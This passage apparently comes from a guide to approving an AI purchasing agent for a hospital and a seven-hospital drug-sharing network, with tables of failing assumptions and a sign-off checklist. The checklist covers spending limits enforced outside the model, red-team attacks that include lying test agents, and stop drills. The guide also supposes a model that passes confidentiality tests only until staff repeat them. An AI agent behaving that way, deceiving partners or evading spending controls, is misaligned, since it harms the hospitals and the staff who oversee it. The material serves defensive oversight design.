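| Two suppliers are hostile instead of one | Twenty boxes of a drug are enough to get a ward through failed deliveries. It now needs 30 | Payments go only to confirmed accounts |
| A thief can act as the finance officer | Payments reach only genuine suppliers, since the thief can confirm a false account | The agent spends no more than 50,000 euros in 30 days |
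| The telephones fail together with the network | Urgent orders get through in time | The agent stays within its spending limits |
| The vendor updates the language model | The agent passes its confidentiality tests, until staff repeat them | The payment program ignores account numbers supplied by the model |

This exercise shows which assumptions most need protection. One stolen password could cost the hospital 50,000 euros in a month, so requiring a second person to confirm every new account would be worthwhile. The director can then decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

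### What to check before signing

The director can accept a risk on the hospital's behalf because the director has authority over the agent and can stop it. But when seven hospitals share a scarce drug, none of them can accept a risk for the other six. They also shouldn't have to trust each other's assurance cases, because a dishonest hospital could invent its test results. They need rules that each hospital can check using its own records and software.

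If the purchasing agent fails an item, the director can still approve a narrower role, such as drafting payments for a person to send.

| Item | The director can sign if | Each of the seven hospitals must be able to |
|---|---|---|
| The right rules | Staff have tested the rules on agreed histories and settled any differences with a second team's list | Read the same signed rules and run its own examples through them |
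| Money and vials | A program outside the model enforces the account list and spending limits, and no other route to the money exists | Recalculate every share from the signed claims |
| Resistance to attack | People who know the defences have attacked the whole system, and the report gives successes by number of attempts | Attack a copy of the shared protocol with its own test agents, including two that lie |
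| Assumptions | Each has a named owner and a plan for what happens if it fails | Check every member against the health authority's licences, and find out which members use the same software company |
| Remaining risk | The director has seen the largest plausible loss in euros and in days without a drug | Limit how many vials it contributes, and withdraw before a rule change takes effect |
| Stopping | Staff have stopped the agent in a drill, and the fallback has placed an urgent order | Stop its own agent, and confirm in a drill that three votes pause all shipments |
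| Expiry | The approval has an end date and a list of changes that end it sooner | See when permission to ship expires and count the five votes that renew it |
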